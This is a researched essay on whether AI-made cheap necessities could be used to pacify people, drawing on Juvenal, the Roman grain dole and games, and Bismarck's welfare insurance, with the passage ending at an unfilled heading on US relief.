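# Bread and circuses and AI: would cheap food, water, medicine and housing be used to keep people quiet?

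## The argument and where the phrase comes from

"Bread and circuses" means food and entertainment that keep a population content and out of politics. The Roman poet Juvenal coined the phrase in *Satire X* early in the second century AD, when the Roman state gave free grain to part of the city's population and put on chariot races and other games. Writers have since applied it to things such as welfare payments, television and spectator sport. People now use it in arguments about artificial intelligence because many expect AI and robots to make the necessities of life very cheap, and some of them wonder who will hand out those necessities and what the providers will want in return.

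In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Stevenson quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, promising "radical abundance", and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promising a future with "no scarcity". She fears that the gains will reach most people late, as they did in the early Industrial Revolution, and that people will lose the sense of purpose that work gave them. The bread-and-circuses fear is different because it concerns what happens once the goods have arrived.

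In April 2026 Musk called for a "universal high income", paid by federal check, as the remedy for unemployment caused by AI. The blogger Betteridge (2026) replied the same month in *Frumentatio!* (Latin for a distribution of grain) that this would be a new grain dole. On his account, large estates worked by slaves had taken over the small farms that once made Roman citizens independent. The dole kept the people who had lost their farms dependent and politically quiet, without giving the farms back. He argues that Musk's payment would likewise leave the ownership of AI models, computers and data unchanged. People who now depend on an employer would depend on the state instead, and the question of who should own the machines would be settled before the public had properly debated it.

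Betteridge knows that the left has its own case for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. On that view, it would give workers more power, because someone who can live without a wage can turn down a bad one. He cares about whether the state making the payments is accountable to the people who receive them, and he thinks Musk's political allies would prefer that it were not. His argument is serious, but he gives no evidence for the Roman half of it, the claim that free grain kept people quiet. His point about ownership doesn't need that evidence, because a payment could leave all the power with the owners of AI even if every recipient regularly protested against them.

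### What Juvenal wrote

The poem is about foolish prayers, and the passage containing "bread and circuses" deals with prayers for power. Its example is Sejanus, who ran Rome for the absent emperor Tiberius until AD 31, when Tiberius had him killed. A cheering crowd watches his corpse go by on a hook while founders melt his statues down for pots and pans. Someone asks what the charge was. People know only that a long letter came from Capri, where the emperor lived, and they accept that as an answer.

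Juvenal then writes that the Roman people follow fortune and would have hailed Sejanus as emperor within the hour if his luck had held. The phrase comes from the next lines (77–81), where he says that the people have let go of their cares ever since they have had no votes to sell. They used to hand out military commands, high offices and legions, but now they hold themselves back and long anxiously for only two things, *panem et circenses*.

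The historian Devereaux (2024) points out in *Collections* that the order of events matters. The people first lose the vote, then give up their *curas*, a word that covers both their concern for public business and their formal oversight of it, and only then long for bread and games. No emperor in the passage offers grain in exchange for the vote or uses grain to hold the people down. About thirty lines later, the poem mentions a man, probably Julius Caesar or Augustus, who tamed the Romans with a whip.

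So the lines mock the public rather than describe a ruler's plan. They are also hard to read as a call to win back the vote, because the poem's general advice is to stop wanting power. And they offer a rival explanation for why the crowd stays out of politics, which is fear. Bystanders hurry to kick Sejanus's body and make sure their slaves see them do it, so that no one can denounce them later.

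Devereaux suspects that the modern meaning arose among upper-class young men of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who read Juvenal when they learned Latin at school and used the phrase to sneer at new voters or at programs that fed the poor. Those readers brought to the poem the idea that bread and games made the Romans lose their freedom. The idea may still be true, but the poem isn't evidence for it.

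### Five premises

As a claim about AI, the fear needs five things to be true, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Supply: food, water, medicine and housing become very cheap. Falling prices for those particular goods would support this. Prices that stay high after production has become cheap, because someone holds the land, the building permit or the patent, would count against it. An AI model is already close to a near-zero-cost good, one of which another unit costs almost nothing to make. An apartment is not.

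2. Control: some party can grant the goods or withhold them. A single supplier, or an official who can stop a payment, is evidence for this premise. Competing suppliers, rights that courts enforce, and households that can produce for themselves are evidence against it.

3. Motive: that party wants a quiet public. The best evidence is what rulers and owners wrote to one another when they set a benefit up. The choice of recipients also helps, since someone who is buying quiet will pay the people most able to make trouble, and those are often not the poorest. A benefit that the recipients voted for themselves points the other way.

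4. Effect: provision makes people quieter. Quiet alone proves little, because police and exhaustion produce it too. The useful comparison is between people who received something and similar people who did not, ideally in a natural experiment, where chance or geography decided who got it. If the recipients vote and organize more than the others, the premise is in trouble.

5. Loss: the quiet people lose power that they would otherwise have kept. To show this, one needs a right or an office that disappeared after the public had gone quiet, and that opposition could have saved. Juvenal's sequence fails the test, since his Romans lost the vote before they lost interest.

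If food became so cheap that any village could make its own, nobody could gain much by threatening to withhold it. The fear that cheap goods would be used to keep people quiet therefore applies only if a few people control the machines, land or licenses needed to produce them. Stevenson expects something like this in the early years of AI, when models that cost almost nothing to copy could let a few firms capture an outsized share of the value.

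The argument's least necessary premise is that someone intends to keep the public quiet. If cheap necessities have that effect without anyone intending it, people may lose just as much, but the remedy would be different because there would be no plot to expose.

### Sedation, buying off, dependence and neglect

People who talk about bread and circuses usually conflate several mechanisms that work and fail in different ways. All of them are forms of pacification, which means making a population less likely to oppose those in power, by any means and for any reason.

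Sedation works through comfort or distraction. For example, a man who used to go to town council meetings might now spend those evenings watching a series, and after a year be unable to name anyone on the council. He has lost interest without anyone threatening him or making a bargain with him.

Buying off, which political scientists call co-optation, is an exchange. For example, residents organize against a quarry, then drop their objection when the quarry company offers to build the town a sports hall. They still dislike the quarry just as much and follow its affairs closely, but they have decided that the hall is worth more to them than the fight.

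Dependence keeps people quiet because they fear losing what they depend on. A farm worker whose house belongs to the farm says nothing about an unsafe tractor because the farmer could evict the family. The worker hasn't agreed to stay quiet in exchange for the house, and may be furious.

An outside observer would see the same silence in all three cases. The differences appear when something changes.

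| | If the benefit is cut | If the benefit becomes a guaranteed right | What people think in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation | Little protest, since few people follow the decision | Little change | Not much about public affairs |
| Buying off | Protest, and the old demands return | The giver loses leverage, and the old demands may return | They still want a say, but have accepted a trade |
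| Dependence | Silence while the threat hangs over them, protest once the benefit has gone | People speak up | They object, and will show it in a secret ballot |

The column on cuts gives the clearest test of whether benefits sedate people or buy them off. If crowds fill the streets when a government takes away a subsidy, the subsidy had not sedated them. A ruler could cut benefits whenever they liked if the public were sedated, but would have to keep paying a public that had been bought off, and might have to pay more each time.

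The rival prediction is neglect, in which rulers who no longer need or fear the public give it little or nothing. For example, a mining company might run a clinic and a shop for the town where its miners live, then close both when the seam runs out. The company has no reason to keep the townspeople quiet, because their anger can no longer hurt it. The predictions of pacification and neglect differ on what happens as people become less useful to those in power. Benefits should hold up or grow if rulers still fear unrest, but otherwise they should shrink along with the need for workers, soldiers and votes. For anyone worried about an economy that runs without human labor, neglect may well be the worse prospect.

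### Older versions of the idea

La Boétie's *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* is the classic statement of the claim that rulers deliberately use pleasure to keep people obedient. He wrote it in about 1552, while he was a student, though scholars still argue over how much of the text is his. He wanted to know why so many people obey one man whose only power is what they give him. Part of his answer is that rulers use plays, gladiators and public feasts as bait. He says Roman tyrants gave out wheat, wine and a coin, and the crowd cheered without noticing that it was getting back a little of its own property. His main example is Cyrus of Persia, who is supposed to have subdued the rebellious Lydians by opening brothels, taverns and public games in their capital.

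The older account, in Herodotus's *Histories*, is harsher. The captive Lydian king Croesus advises Cyrus first to forbid the Lydians weapons, then to dress them in tunics and soft boots and have them teach their sons music, dancing and shopkeeping. He doesn't mention taverns or free food. Cyrus also orders his men to enslave those who had joined the Lydians in attacking Sardis, the capital. La Boétie himself writes that tyranny depends mainly on a chain of profit, not on shows: five or six men share the tyrant's plunder, six hundred profit under them, six thousand under those, and so on down to millions. These payments buy off the people who help the tyrant rule.

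In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville imagined a mild "tutelary power", rather than a tyrant, ruling over a mass of equal and isolated people. It would provide for their security, supply their needs, ease their pleasures and keep them in permanent childhood. They would elect it, shaking off their dependence just long enough to choose a master. He thought the real damage would come through small matters, because people who never manage their own minor affairs lose the habit of deciding and then choose their rulers badly. The result would be a flock of "timid and industrious animals". These people still work, and Tocqueville does not say what they would become if they did not. He thought Rome had seen nothing like this, since the emperors' tyranny fell very hard on a few people and left most of daily life alone.

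The image that now comes most readily to mind is from Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the state hands out soma, a drug that removes distress. In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) worried that real citizens might soon ask for "television and hamburgers" in place of liberty and its responsibilities. Yet the novel complicates the rule that a sedated public does not protest. A group of low-caste workers riot when a character called John throws their soma ration out of a window to set them free. According to American Literature's *Chapter 15 Summary*, the police arrive with soothing recorded voices, water pistols full of anesthetic and tanks of soma vapor. The workers want only the drug back. Sedated people may therefore fight for the sedative, but unlike people whom a ruler has bought off, they do not return to an older political demand when they become angry.

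In *Politics*, Aristotle held nearly the opposite view of how tyrants survive. He wrote that they keep their subjects poor so that the subjects cannot maintain a guard of their own and are too busy earning their daily bread to plot. He thought the pyramids of Egypt and the great temples of Greek tyrants were built to keep people busy and poor, and he cited taxes at Syracuse that took the citizens' entire property within five years. He also described a gentler method, in which the tyrant poses as a careful steward of public money and beautifies the city, but it doesn't include free food either. If Aristotle was right, a ruler who supplied everyone's needs from automated farms and factories would give the public the spare means and time that a tyrant has most reason to deny them.

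## Rome: free grain and public games

The Roman state supplied grain to part of the capital's population for almost six hundred years, first at a low price and later free, in what historians call the grain dole. The people who received it had voted for it. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, a tribune elected by the common people to protect their interests, carried the law through the popular assembly against fierce opposition from conservative landowners. It let citizens in Rome buy five *modii* of wheat a month, about 33 kilograms, at a fixed price below the market rate. Cicero tells a story in which Piso, a former consul who had fought the law, turned up for his ration and told Gracchus that he didn't want his property shared out, but would come for his part if it was.

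Gracchus wanted popularity, but he was also building on an old practice. As Devereaux points out, Livy's history records attempts to even out grain prices from 508 BC, a year after the traditional start of the Republic. Harvests varied so much that most large Mediterranean cities took similar measures.

The scheme grew and shrank as politicians fought over it. Sulla, a general who made himself dictator, seems to have abolished it around 81 BC. It returned within a decade for about 40,000 men, and in 62 BC the senator Cato the Younger persuaded his colleagues to extend it to many more of the poor. Four years later the tribune Clodius made the grain free, and the list of recipients grew to about 320,000. This made Clodius popular, and he used his popularity to stir people up rather than keep them quiet, filling the streets with supporters who fought his rivals' gangs for years. Julius Caesar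 then cut the list to 150,000. Augustus, the first emperor, settled on about 200,000, and the number stayed near that for centuries.

For the first two centuries AD the state gave out unmilled grain, which recipients had to grind and bake themselves or take to a bakery that kept a share. In the third century it switched to bread. The emperor Septimius Severus added olive oil, and Aurelian added pork and wine.

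### Who was on the list

The list was for male citizens who lived in Rome. It left out most women, all slaves and all foreigners, however poor. Suetonius writes in *The Life of Augustus* that during one severe food shortage, Augustus expelled from the city the slaves who were up for sale, the schools of gladiators, some of the household slaves and all foreigners except doctors and teachers. This looks like neglect, with an exception for useful people.

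The dole also left out the people who grew the grain. Most of it came from Egypt and North Africa, with more from Sicily and Sardinia, and the state took much of it as tax. Though free to recipients, the grain was expensive to grow and ship, and provincial farmers bore much of the cost, so Rome doesn't test the supply premise.

A ruler who wanted to keep people quiet would choose recipients like these, because a citizen in the capital could protest at the palace and an Egyptian farmer could not. But the choice also fits an older Roman idea that citizens were entitled to a share of what their armies had conquered. We can't tell from the list of recipients which reason the emperors had in mind.

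At 33 kilograms a month, 200,000 men received about 79,000 tonnes of grain a year. The historians Mattingly and Aldrete put the city's grain imports at 237,000 tonnes for a million inhabitants, which would make the dole a third of the total. Geoffrey Rickman, whose *The Corn Supply of Ancient Rome* (1980) is the standard work, estimated that the city needed 272,000 tonnes, of which the dole would be 29 percent. Devereaux puts the share at about a fifth, which implies that the city consumed nearly 400,000 tonnes. On any of these estimates, Romans got most of their grain in other ways, and they had to buy or find the rest of their food too.

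Mattingly and Aldrete estimate their total would give each inhabitant 2,326 calories a day. At the same rate, one ration is about 3,900 calories a day, which two adults could live on, but not three. Devereaux thinks a normal household needed between 100 and 200 *modii* a year, and the dole supplied 60, so recipients had to work. According to Suetonius, Augustus planned to hand out grain tickets only three times a year so that collecting them would take people away from their jobs less often. The people asked to keep the monthly distribution, and he gave in.

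That weakens the idea that free grain gave the emperor control over people, because striking a man off the list would have made him poorer without starving him. Some families also grew vegetables and other food inside the city, as *Food Provisioning and Social Control in Ancient Rome* describes. But Erdkamp (2009), in *Urban food supply and grain market intervention*, argues that Roman authorities and leading citizens had no particular respect for market forces, and that a person's access to food depended on ties to the emperor, his officials and the great landowners. So even a man without a grain ticket might have had to avoid offending a patron.

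### Water

Augustus's son-in-law Agrippa built new aqueducts and, according to Pliny the Elder, seven hundred public basins in a single year. Water was the closest thing Rome had to a near-zero-cost good, because once the channels were built, gravity brought it down from the hills. Slaves and foreigners could fill a jar at a street basin as easily as citizens could, and officials had no practical way to stop one troublesome person from drinking. But a rich household that wanted its own pipe needed the emperor's permission.

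When people complained to Augustus that wine was scarce and expensive, he answered that Agrippa had built enough aqueducts to keep anyone from going thirsty. Suetonius tells the story as proof that Augustus cared more about the public good than about popularity. It also shows that free water did not stop people from asking for more, and that a ruler could use a cheap necessity as an excuse to refuse them anything better.

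### What the rulers wanted

The clearest example of a Roman giving out grain to keep people quiet comes from the Republic. In 63 BC the senate crushed a conspiracy led by Catiline, who had promised to cancel debts. Plutarch writes that Cato the Younger feared Caesar would stir up the poor next, so he persuaded the senate to add poor and landless citizens to the grain list, at a cost of 1,250 talents a year. Plutarch says this ended the danger, but he admired Cato and wrote about 150 years later. If the grain did calm the city, it didn't do so for long, because Clodius had the streets in uproar by 58 BC.

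Augustus was much less keen on free grain. Suetonius quotes him as writing that he had been strongly inclined to end the distributions for good, because people relied on them and neglected farming. He kept them because he was sure that someone would bring them back one day to win popular favor. He seems to have feared that a rival could use their return against him, a motive the bread-and-circuses story usually leaves out. He had the same worry about entertainment, and limited how much other magistrates could spend on gladiators while he put on bigger shows than anyone before him.

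His successor Tiberius told the senate in AD 22 that the grain supply was the emperor's personal duty, and that neglecting it would bring "the utter ruin of the state". Vespasian, who ruled from AD 69 to 79, preferred to give people work. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Emperor and the Plebs*, a collection of ancient texts, includes Suetonius's story of an engineer who offered Vespasian a machine that could cheaply move heavy columns up to the Capitol. Vespasian rewarded him but refused to use it, saying he had to be allowed to feed the poor. He evidently did not think the grain dole could replace their wages.

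The same collection has the bluntest ancient statement of the theory. Fronto, who taught the future emperor Marcus Aurelius, wrote in the mid-second century that grain and entertainment did more than anything else to hold the Roman people, and that attending to both was the height of political wisdom. He thought a ruler who neglected grain would do more damage, but one who neglected the shows would be more unpopular, because money handouts pleased only the people on the grain list, one by one, while shows pleased everybody. Fronto's Latin verb, *teneri*, can mean either that grain and shows kept the Romans under control or only that they held the Romans' interest. His remarks about unpopularity suggest that he was thinking at least partly about control.

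Paul Veyne, the French historian who wrote the largest modern book on the subject, *Le Pain et le cirque* (1976), came to reject this kind of explanation. In a 1978 essay, published in English in Davidson (1997), *Foucault and His Interlocutors*, he says he was wrong to treat bread and circuses as a way of establishing a relation between rulers and ruled. He argues that if all peoples need to be fed and amused, and all rulers want them depoliticized or loving, then every state should have had bread and circuses, but only Rome did.

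Veyne argues that Roman senators and emperors thought of the people as a flock on the move. A herdsman feeds hungry animals because a thin flock can't defend itself against wolves. Citizens got free bread and destitute slaves didn't, because slaves weren't part of the flock. The herdsman also approves of gladiators, because watching them toughens the animals, and disapproves of pantomime, a kind of danced drama, because it softens them. This preference is a good argument against the idea that the games were meant to sedate people, since a ruler who wanted a drowsy public would have chosen pantomime. But pantomime was hugely popular under the emperors, who banned it only occasionally.

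The essay is right that a general wish for obedience cannot explain why Rome chose free grain and games in particular. But Veyne's herdsman also beats the animals that stray, so keeping order was part of his job. Cato's reported fear of the poor and Fronto's advice are also hard to dismiss. Roman rulers probably paid for several reasons, including wanting a quiet city.

### When the grain ran short

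Food shortages repeatedly led to riots in Rome, whereas a public sedated by free grain should have protested little. Peter Garnsey showed in *Famine and Food Supply in the Graeco-Roman World* (1988) that food crises were common in the ancient Mediterranean, although real famine was rare.

In AD 32 high prices nearly caused a riot, and crowds in the theater made demands for several days. Tiberius scolded the senate and magistrates for not restraining the crowds. But he also answered the complaint by naming the provinces that sent him grain and pointing out that he imported far more than Augustus had.

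In AD 51, when Rome had fifteen days' food left, a mob surrounded Claudius while he was hearing cases in the Forum and drove him into a far corner, until soldiers forced a way through, according to Tacitus in *The Annals* (2017 translation). Suetonius adds that people threw bread at him and that he only just got back to the palace, through a back door. The riot led to a better food supply. Claudius promised to cover merchants' losses from winter storms and offered bounties to shipbuilders. Graham (2023), in *Imperial Responses to the Food Crisis that Began under Claudius*, explains that Claudius and Nero also responded with a huge new harbor at Portus, near the mouth of the Tiber, which brought in grain and provided jobs.

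In AD 190 a crowd brought down Cleander, a former slave who ran the government for the emperor Commodus. Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, says that the official in charge of grain worsened a shortage so that people would blame Cleander. During chariot races one day, a group of children ran into the Circus Maximus shouting slogans. The spectators joined in, then set out for the villa where Commodus was staying, blessing the emperor and cursing Cleander. Cleander's soldiers killed some of them but could not stop the rest. Commodus was terrified and had Cleander put to death.

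The pattern lasted into the fourth century. Ammianus Marcellinus writes in *Res Gestae* (1935 translation) that when storms kept the grain ships from port, a crowd threatened Tertullus, the prefect of the city. Tertullus calmed the crowd by holding out his small sons and saying that the boys would starve along with everyone else.

None of these crowds asked for the vote back, so they are a poor example of buying off, in which an old political demand returns when the payments stop. They look more like the workers in *Brave New World*, who riot only to get their soma. But Romans with a regular food supply also protested about other things, and Nero used force to stop them. In AD 61 a slave murdered his master, and the senate decided to follow an old rule and execute every slave in the household, about four hundred people. A crowd besieged the senate house to save them and threatened to use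 stones and firebrands. Nero lined the route to the execution with soldiers. The next year, after he divorced his popular wife Octavia and married Poppaea, people pulled down Poppaea's statues and carried Octavia's through the Forum covered in flowers. Soldiers drove them out of the palace with whips.

### Did the games distract people or let them speak?

Augustus's shows drew such crowds that he had to post guards around the city to protect the empty houses from robbers. As the distraction theory holds, the races no doubt took many of the tens of thousands of spectators' minds off politics. They also brought those spectators together in front of the one man who could give them what they wanted.

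Cameron (1976) argues in *Circus Factions* that the theater and circus took over some of the political role of the assemblies. He begins with Cicero, who said in 56 BC that the Roman people made their will known at public meetings, elections and the games. Cicero thought the first two had become so corrupt that only the games could be trusted. In 59 BC he had described an audience roaring as an actor delivered line after line at the expense of Pompey, then one of the most powerful men in Rome, and nobody clapping when Caesar came in. Cicero was a biased witness, because theater crowds had also cheered for him, but Cameron finds other writers who took such demonstrations seriously.

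The habit continued after the elections ended. Audiences took lines from plays as jokes about Augustus's sex life and Tiberius's behavior on Capri. An actor called Datus sang "Goodbye father, goodbye mother" in front of Nero while miming drinking and then swimming. This was soon after the deaths of Claudius, whom many thought Agrippina had poisoned, and of Agrippina herself, whom Nero had tried to drown. Nero only banished him from Italy. According to Cameron, Caligula and Domitian are the only emperors recorded as executing actors for such jokes. Emperors also had to appear to enjoy the shows. Augustus gave the races his full attention, perhaps because people had complained that Caesar spent them reading letters and answering petitions.

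Spectators could shout for a concession and sometimes get it, but they had no right to an answer and no way to remove an emperor who refused. According to Josephus, when a crowd at the circus begged Caligula to lower taxes, he had the loudest of them arrested and killed.

Some of the passion was about sport. By the fifth century the great cities of the eastern empire had two large groups of fans, the Blues and the Greens, named after racing colors. Mike Dash History's *Blues versus Greens* (2012) explains that historians long thought of them as something like political parties, with the Blues for the ruling classes and the Greens for the people. Cameron rejected this view and thought they were fan clubs. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he wrote that Blues hated Greens "simply because they were Greens". In 507 a star charioteer called Porphyrius began winning for the Greens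 of Antioch after a run of defeats. The Greens celebrated by rioting, burning a synagogue and fighting the police and the army. Public entertainment had made them more violent, and no one has found a political aim behind the riot.

Cameron may have gone too far in claiming that the factions had no political motives. *Mob Politics*, a later study, reports that recent scholars dispute this, and the Nika revolt in Constantinople is strong evidence for their view. In January 532 the two factions asked the emperor Justinian to pardon a Blue and a Green who had survived a botched hanging. He ignored them, and they joined forces, shouting *Nika*, "conquer". They burned much of the city center and demanded that Justinian dismiss three unpopular officials. He did, but they still crowned a rival emperor in one of the city's forums and took him to the Hippodrome, the racetrack. Justinian's generals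 trapped the crowd there and killed more than thirty thousand people, according to the historian Procopius, who was close to one of the generals.

Constantinople had free bread and chariot races, and neither prevented the revolt. The races had given people leaders, slogans to chant together and a place to gather, so two groups of fans could start an uprising within days. Justinian seems to have concluded the same, since he held no races for a long time afterwards.

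### What the people lost

The oldest explanation for how the Roman people lost the power to elect their magistrates is that their rulers bribed them. Tacitus begins *The Annals*, in the translation on Early Christian Writings, by saying that Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts, the populace with cheap grain and everybody with "the sweets of repose". Theodor Mommsen, a nineteenth-century German historian, thought the damage began earlier. In a passage that Ellopos reproduces, he blames the officials of the Republic for undermining the old public spirit by courting voters with grain and games. But officials court voters only while votes matter, so Mommsen's evidence can't show how votes stopped mattering.

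The timing is also evidence against a bribe. The list of grain recipients was longest in the 50s BC, when elections still mattered, and Caesar more than halved it while he was making himself sole ruler. Devereaux thinks the Romans gave up their votes for peace. There had been civil wars on and off for sixty years, and he roughly estimates that Italy had supplied around 170,000 soldiers a year, most of whom ended up fighting other Romans. His cost estimates also support this view, with about 60 million sesterces a year spent on the grain and well over 400 million on Augustus's army.

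Peace was probably the larger part of it, but grain also mattered. In 22 BC, during a food shortage, a crowd shut the senators inside their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. He refused the title and took charge of the grain supply instead. The crowd was loudly demanding absolute power for one man because they believed he could feed them.

The Roman people may also have thought they were giving up little. The historian Rostovtzeff complained that they made no protest when Tiberius ended their elections, and insisted only on being fed and amused. Cameron replies that voting had long since stopped benefiting them, and that they now took complaints about prices, taxes and unjust decisions straight to the emperor. When Caligula tried to bring elections back in AD 38, the public wasn't interested and too few candidates came forward. People might have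 reacted this way because they were sedated, or because they understood that an emperor would overrule any result he disliked. After Caligula's murder in AD 41, the senate debated restoring the Republic, but Josephus says the common people wanted another emperor because they saw emperors as protection against the greed of senators.

So the dole seems to have made people loyal more than passive. Crowds accused an emperor of failing to feed them, or cursed his ministers, but during the first two centuries they rarely questioned whether there should be an emperor. Of the three mechanisms, buying off is the closest match, except that Romans had won cheap grain by voting, long before anyone asked them to give up the vote.

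Almost all the evidence comes from the elite or from people who wrote for them. Tacitus and Cassius Dio were senators, and both had a low opinion of crowds. Such writers recorded the days when a mob frightened an emperor and had little reason to record the others, so nobody can say how often Romans went hungry without rioting. It is also impossible to compare men on the grain list with similar men who were not on it. Perhaps one in sixty of the empire's people lived in the capital, and most of the rest paid their taxes quietly without any dole. The recipients left very little writing apart from gravestones, a few of which give the day of the month and the numbered entrance where the dead man collected his grain.

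## Germany under Bismarck and relief in the United States

In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire from 1871 to 1890, introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age while he was trying to crush the country's socialist party. Unlike historians of Rome, historians of this period have the ruler's own explanation of why he was providing benefits, as well as election returns from the places where the recipients lived.

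The socialists won 9.1 percent of the vote in 1877, up from 3.2 percent six years earlier. In 1878 the government blamed the party, without clear evidence, for two attempts on the emperor's life that year, and parliament passed the Anti-Socialist Law. *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists* (Kersting, 2025) describes how officials used the law to ban more than 200 associations, including singing clubs, and 400 publications within a year. The law stayed in force until 1890, but socialists could still run for parliament as individuals, and nearly all men over 25 could vote for them.

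### What Bismarck wanted

Bismarck linked the insurance to the ban in *Bismarck's Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers' Compensation* (March 15, 1884), calling help for workers "the complement to the Socialist Law". He said it was unjust to stop workers from defending themselves while doing nothing about the causes of their discontent. He also said socialist leaders would oppose any improvement because "dissatisfied workers are just what they need". He hoped the state could eventually do without the ban if the insurance worked.

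Three years earlier Bismarck had said that he wanted to "create a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed", as Kersting quotes him. The libertarian Mises Wiki's page *Otto von Bismarck* attributes an even plainer remark to him, that a man with a pension to look forward to is "far easier to handle". He is supposed to have compared private servants with servants at court, who put up with more because they expect a pension, which comes close to dependence.

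Bismarck gave other reasons too. In the March speech he said that every state has a duty to help people in distress, and that nobody has any use for the freedom to starve. Insurance also moved some of the cost of poor relief from public funds to workers and employers. Some of his talk about socialists was probably meant to win the votes he needed from politicians who feared socialism more than they liked social spending.

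Bismarck's choice of recipients is better evidence of his motives than his speeches. Sickness insurance was for industrial workers, who were the socialists' core voters. It left out farmers, domestic servants and day laborers, many of whom were poorer but less likely to cause him trouble. He also refused some of the socialists' main demands. Their 1875 program had called for a ten-hour day and a ban on Sunday work. Bismarck insured workers against accidents, but *Bismarck und der Arbeiterschutz* (Ayaß 2002) shows that he blocked new safety rules and limits on working hours, and that the protection of young workers therefore stayed the same from 1853 until 1891.

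### Who paid and who ran the funds

The sickness law of 1883 took effect in December 1884. It gave workers free medical care and medicine, and sick pay of at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks. Workers paid two-thirds of the contributions and employers one-third, so workers, like La Boétie's Roman crowd, were partly getting back their own money. Employers alone paid for accident insurance, which parliament approved in 1884. Workers also shared the cost of the old-age and disability insurance of 1889 with employers and the state. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance*, the old-age pension began at 70 and required 30 years of work, so few people lived to collect it.

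Bismarck wanted a central imperial office to run the accident and old-age schemes but didn't get one. He had even less control over sickness insurance, because workers and employers elected the boards of the local funds. Workers could also join mutual funds that they ran without employers. The socialists held more than a thousand meetings to recruit members for these, while the interior minister urged local officials to stop them. About 800,000 workers belonged to mutual funds in 1885, almost a fifth of everyone insured.

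Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung (2019), in *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline*, give a less political reason for this success: employers preferred to hire members of the mutual funds because they did not have to contribute for them. By 1893 the mutual funds' share had fallen below 10 percent. But socialists evidently did well in the other funds too, since in 1910 an anti-socialist league published a book called *The Rule of Social Democracy in German Health Insurance*.

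Bismarck wanted control but gained little of it. The law set minimum benefits, and workers kept their sick pay even if they voted socialist.

### The socialist vote

*Election Results in Overview*, from German History in Documents and Images, lists the official returns at each election for the party later called the Social Democrats.

| Election | Share of the vote | Seats (of 397) |
|---|---|---|
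| 1878 | 7.6% | 9 |
| 1881 | 6.1% | 12 |
| 1884 | 9.7% | 24 |
| 1887 | 10.1% | 11 |
| 1890 | 19.7% | 35 |
| 1893 | 23.3% | 44 |
| 1898 | 27.2% | 56 |
| 1903 | 31.7% | 81 |
| 1907 | 29.0% | 43 |
| 1912 | 34.8% | 110 |

In 1890 the party won more votes than any other, and Bismarck had to resign soon afterwards. The party's share of the seats was smaller than its share of the votes, partly because rural areas had more districts than their population justified.

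These figures don't prove that Bismarck's insurance failed to slow the socialists' growth. Germany was industrializing fast, and the number of likely socialist voters was growing with it. Without the insurance, the party might have grown even faster.

Kersting tested part of this by comparing 229 Prussian districts over seven elections from 1874 to 1890, allowing for the size of each district's working class. About 35 percent of industrial workers already had health insurance through mines, factories or craft funds, so the law mainly affected the rest. Before the law, the socialist vote followed similar trends in districts where many people would become newly insured and in districts where few would. Afterwards, it rose by about 0.8 percentage points more for each additional 1 percent of the population that was newly insured. The parties allied with Bismarck seem to have lost votes in the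 same places, though that estimate is less certain.

The socialists had already gained from the law at the election of 1884, before the insurance had paid for any doctor's visits. Kersting thinks voters credited them with the law because social reform had been their issue first. Bismarck helped them that November by telling parliament that even this modest progress would not exist if people weren't afraid of the socialists. The party quoted him in its campaigns.

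Kersting's method can only detect differences between districts, so, as he acknowledges, he would have missed any effect that lowered the socialist vote equally everywhere. He also can't tell whether the newly insured workers were the ones who switched. But the districts with the most new recipients moved toward the socialists, when they should have moved away if sickness insurance made people quieter.

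### Did the party become milder?

Even if Bismarck lost votes, the insurance may have given him some of what he wanted by helping to turn a revolutionary party into a reforming one. Soon after the law passed, 19 of the 24 socialist members of parliament wanted to support a government subsidy for steamship lines. The party opposed the colonial policy behind it, but the ships would bring work to shipyards where many people had lost their jobs. Kersting also used the subscription lists of *Der Sozialdemokrat*, an illegal newspaper that represented the party's radicals. He found no sign that the insurance helped the party more in districts where the paper had readers, so radical agitation probably doesn't explain the party's gains. Historians who think the insurance tied workers to the state, such as Hans-Ulrich Wehler, point to the party's support for the war in 1914.

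This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that insurance caused the change. A party with 24 members of parliament has its own reasons to start making deals. The program the Social Democrats adopted at Erfurt in 1891 was also more openly Marxist than the previous one, although its practical demands were for reforms. And a revolution still came in November 1918, after Germany had lost the war.

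Even if the insurance did make the party milder, it didn't buy the workers off. They took the benefits and kept demanding a say in government, in larger numbers at almost every election. They also didn't lose any political rights by taking the benefits. Men on poor relief could not vote, but insurance benefits did not count as poor relief, so sick pay may have allowed some workers who fell ill to keep their vote.

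### What the insurance did for health

Bismarck's insurance saved lives, whatever his motives. Bauernschuster and colleagues compared death rates among industrial workers in Prussia with those among public servants, whose benefits did not change. The two rates followed similar trends until 1884, after which the workers' rate fell faster. They estimate that by 1900 the insurance had cut deaths among workers and their families by 6 to 11 percent, a quarter to almost half of the total fall.

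The effect is surprisingly large, given that doctors at the time had no antibiotics and few vaccines. Much of it came from fewer deaths from infectious diseases, especially tuberculosis. Deaths fell more where funds spent more on doctors, but not where they spent more on sick pay. This is probably because doctors taught families how infections spread, which scientists had only recently worked out. Without insurance, one visit to a doctor could cost a worker more than half a week's wages. The comparison would be misleading if healthier people were moving into industrial jobs, but a second method using death rates for whole counties also showed a fall.

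The funds also sent inspectors to patients' homes without warning, at first to catch people faking illness and later also to check that patients were taking their medicine and obeying the curfew. In Leipzig the inspectors made about 229,000 visits in 1896, and a patient who broke the rules could lose his sick pay. Workers did depend on the funds, but the rules were about illness rather than politics, and workers helped elect the people who enforced them.

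The socialists in parliament voted against the sickness law, mainly because they wanted a broader one. They were right about Bismarck's motives, but if they had blocked the law and got nothing in its place, more of their voters would have died young.

### Relief and riots in the United States

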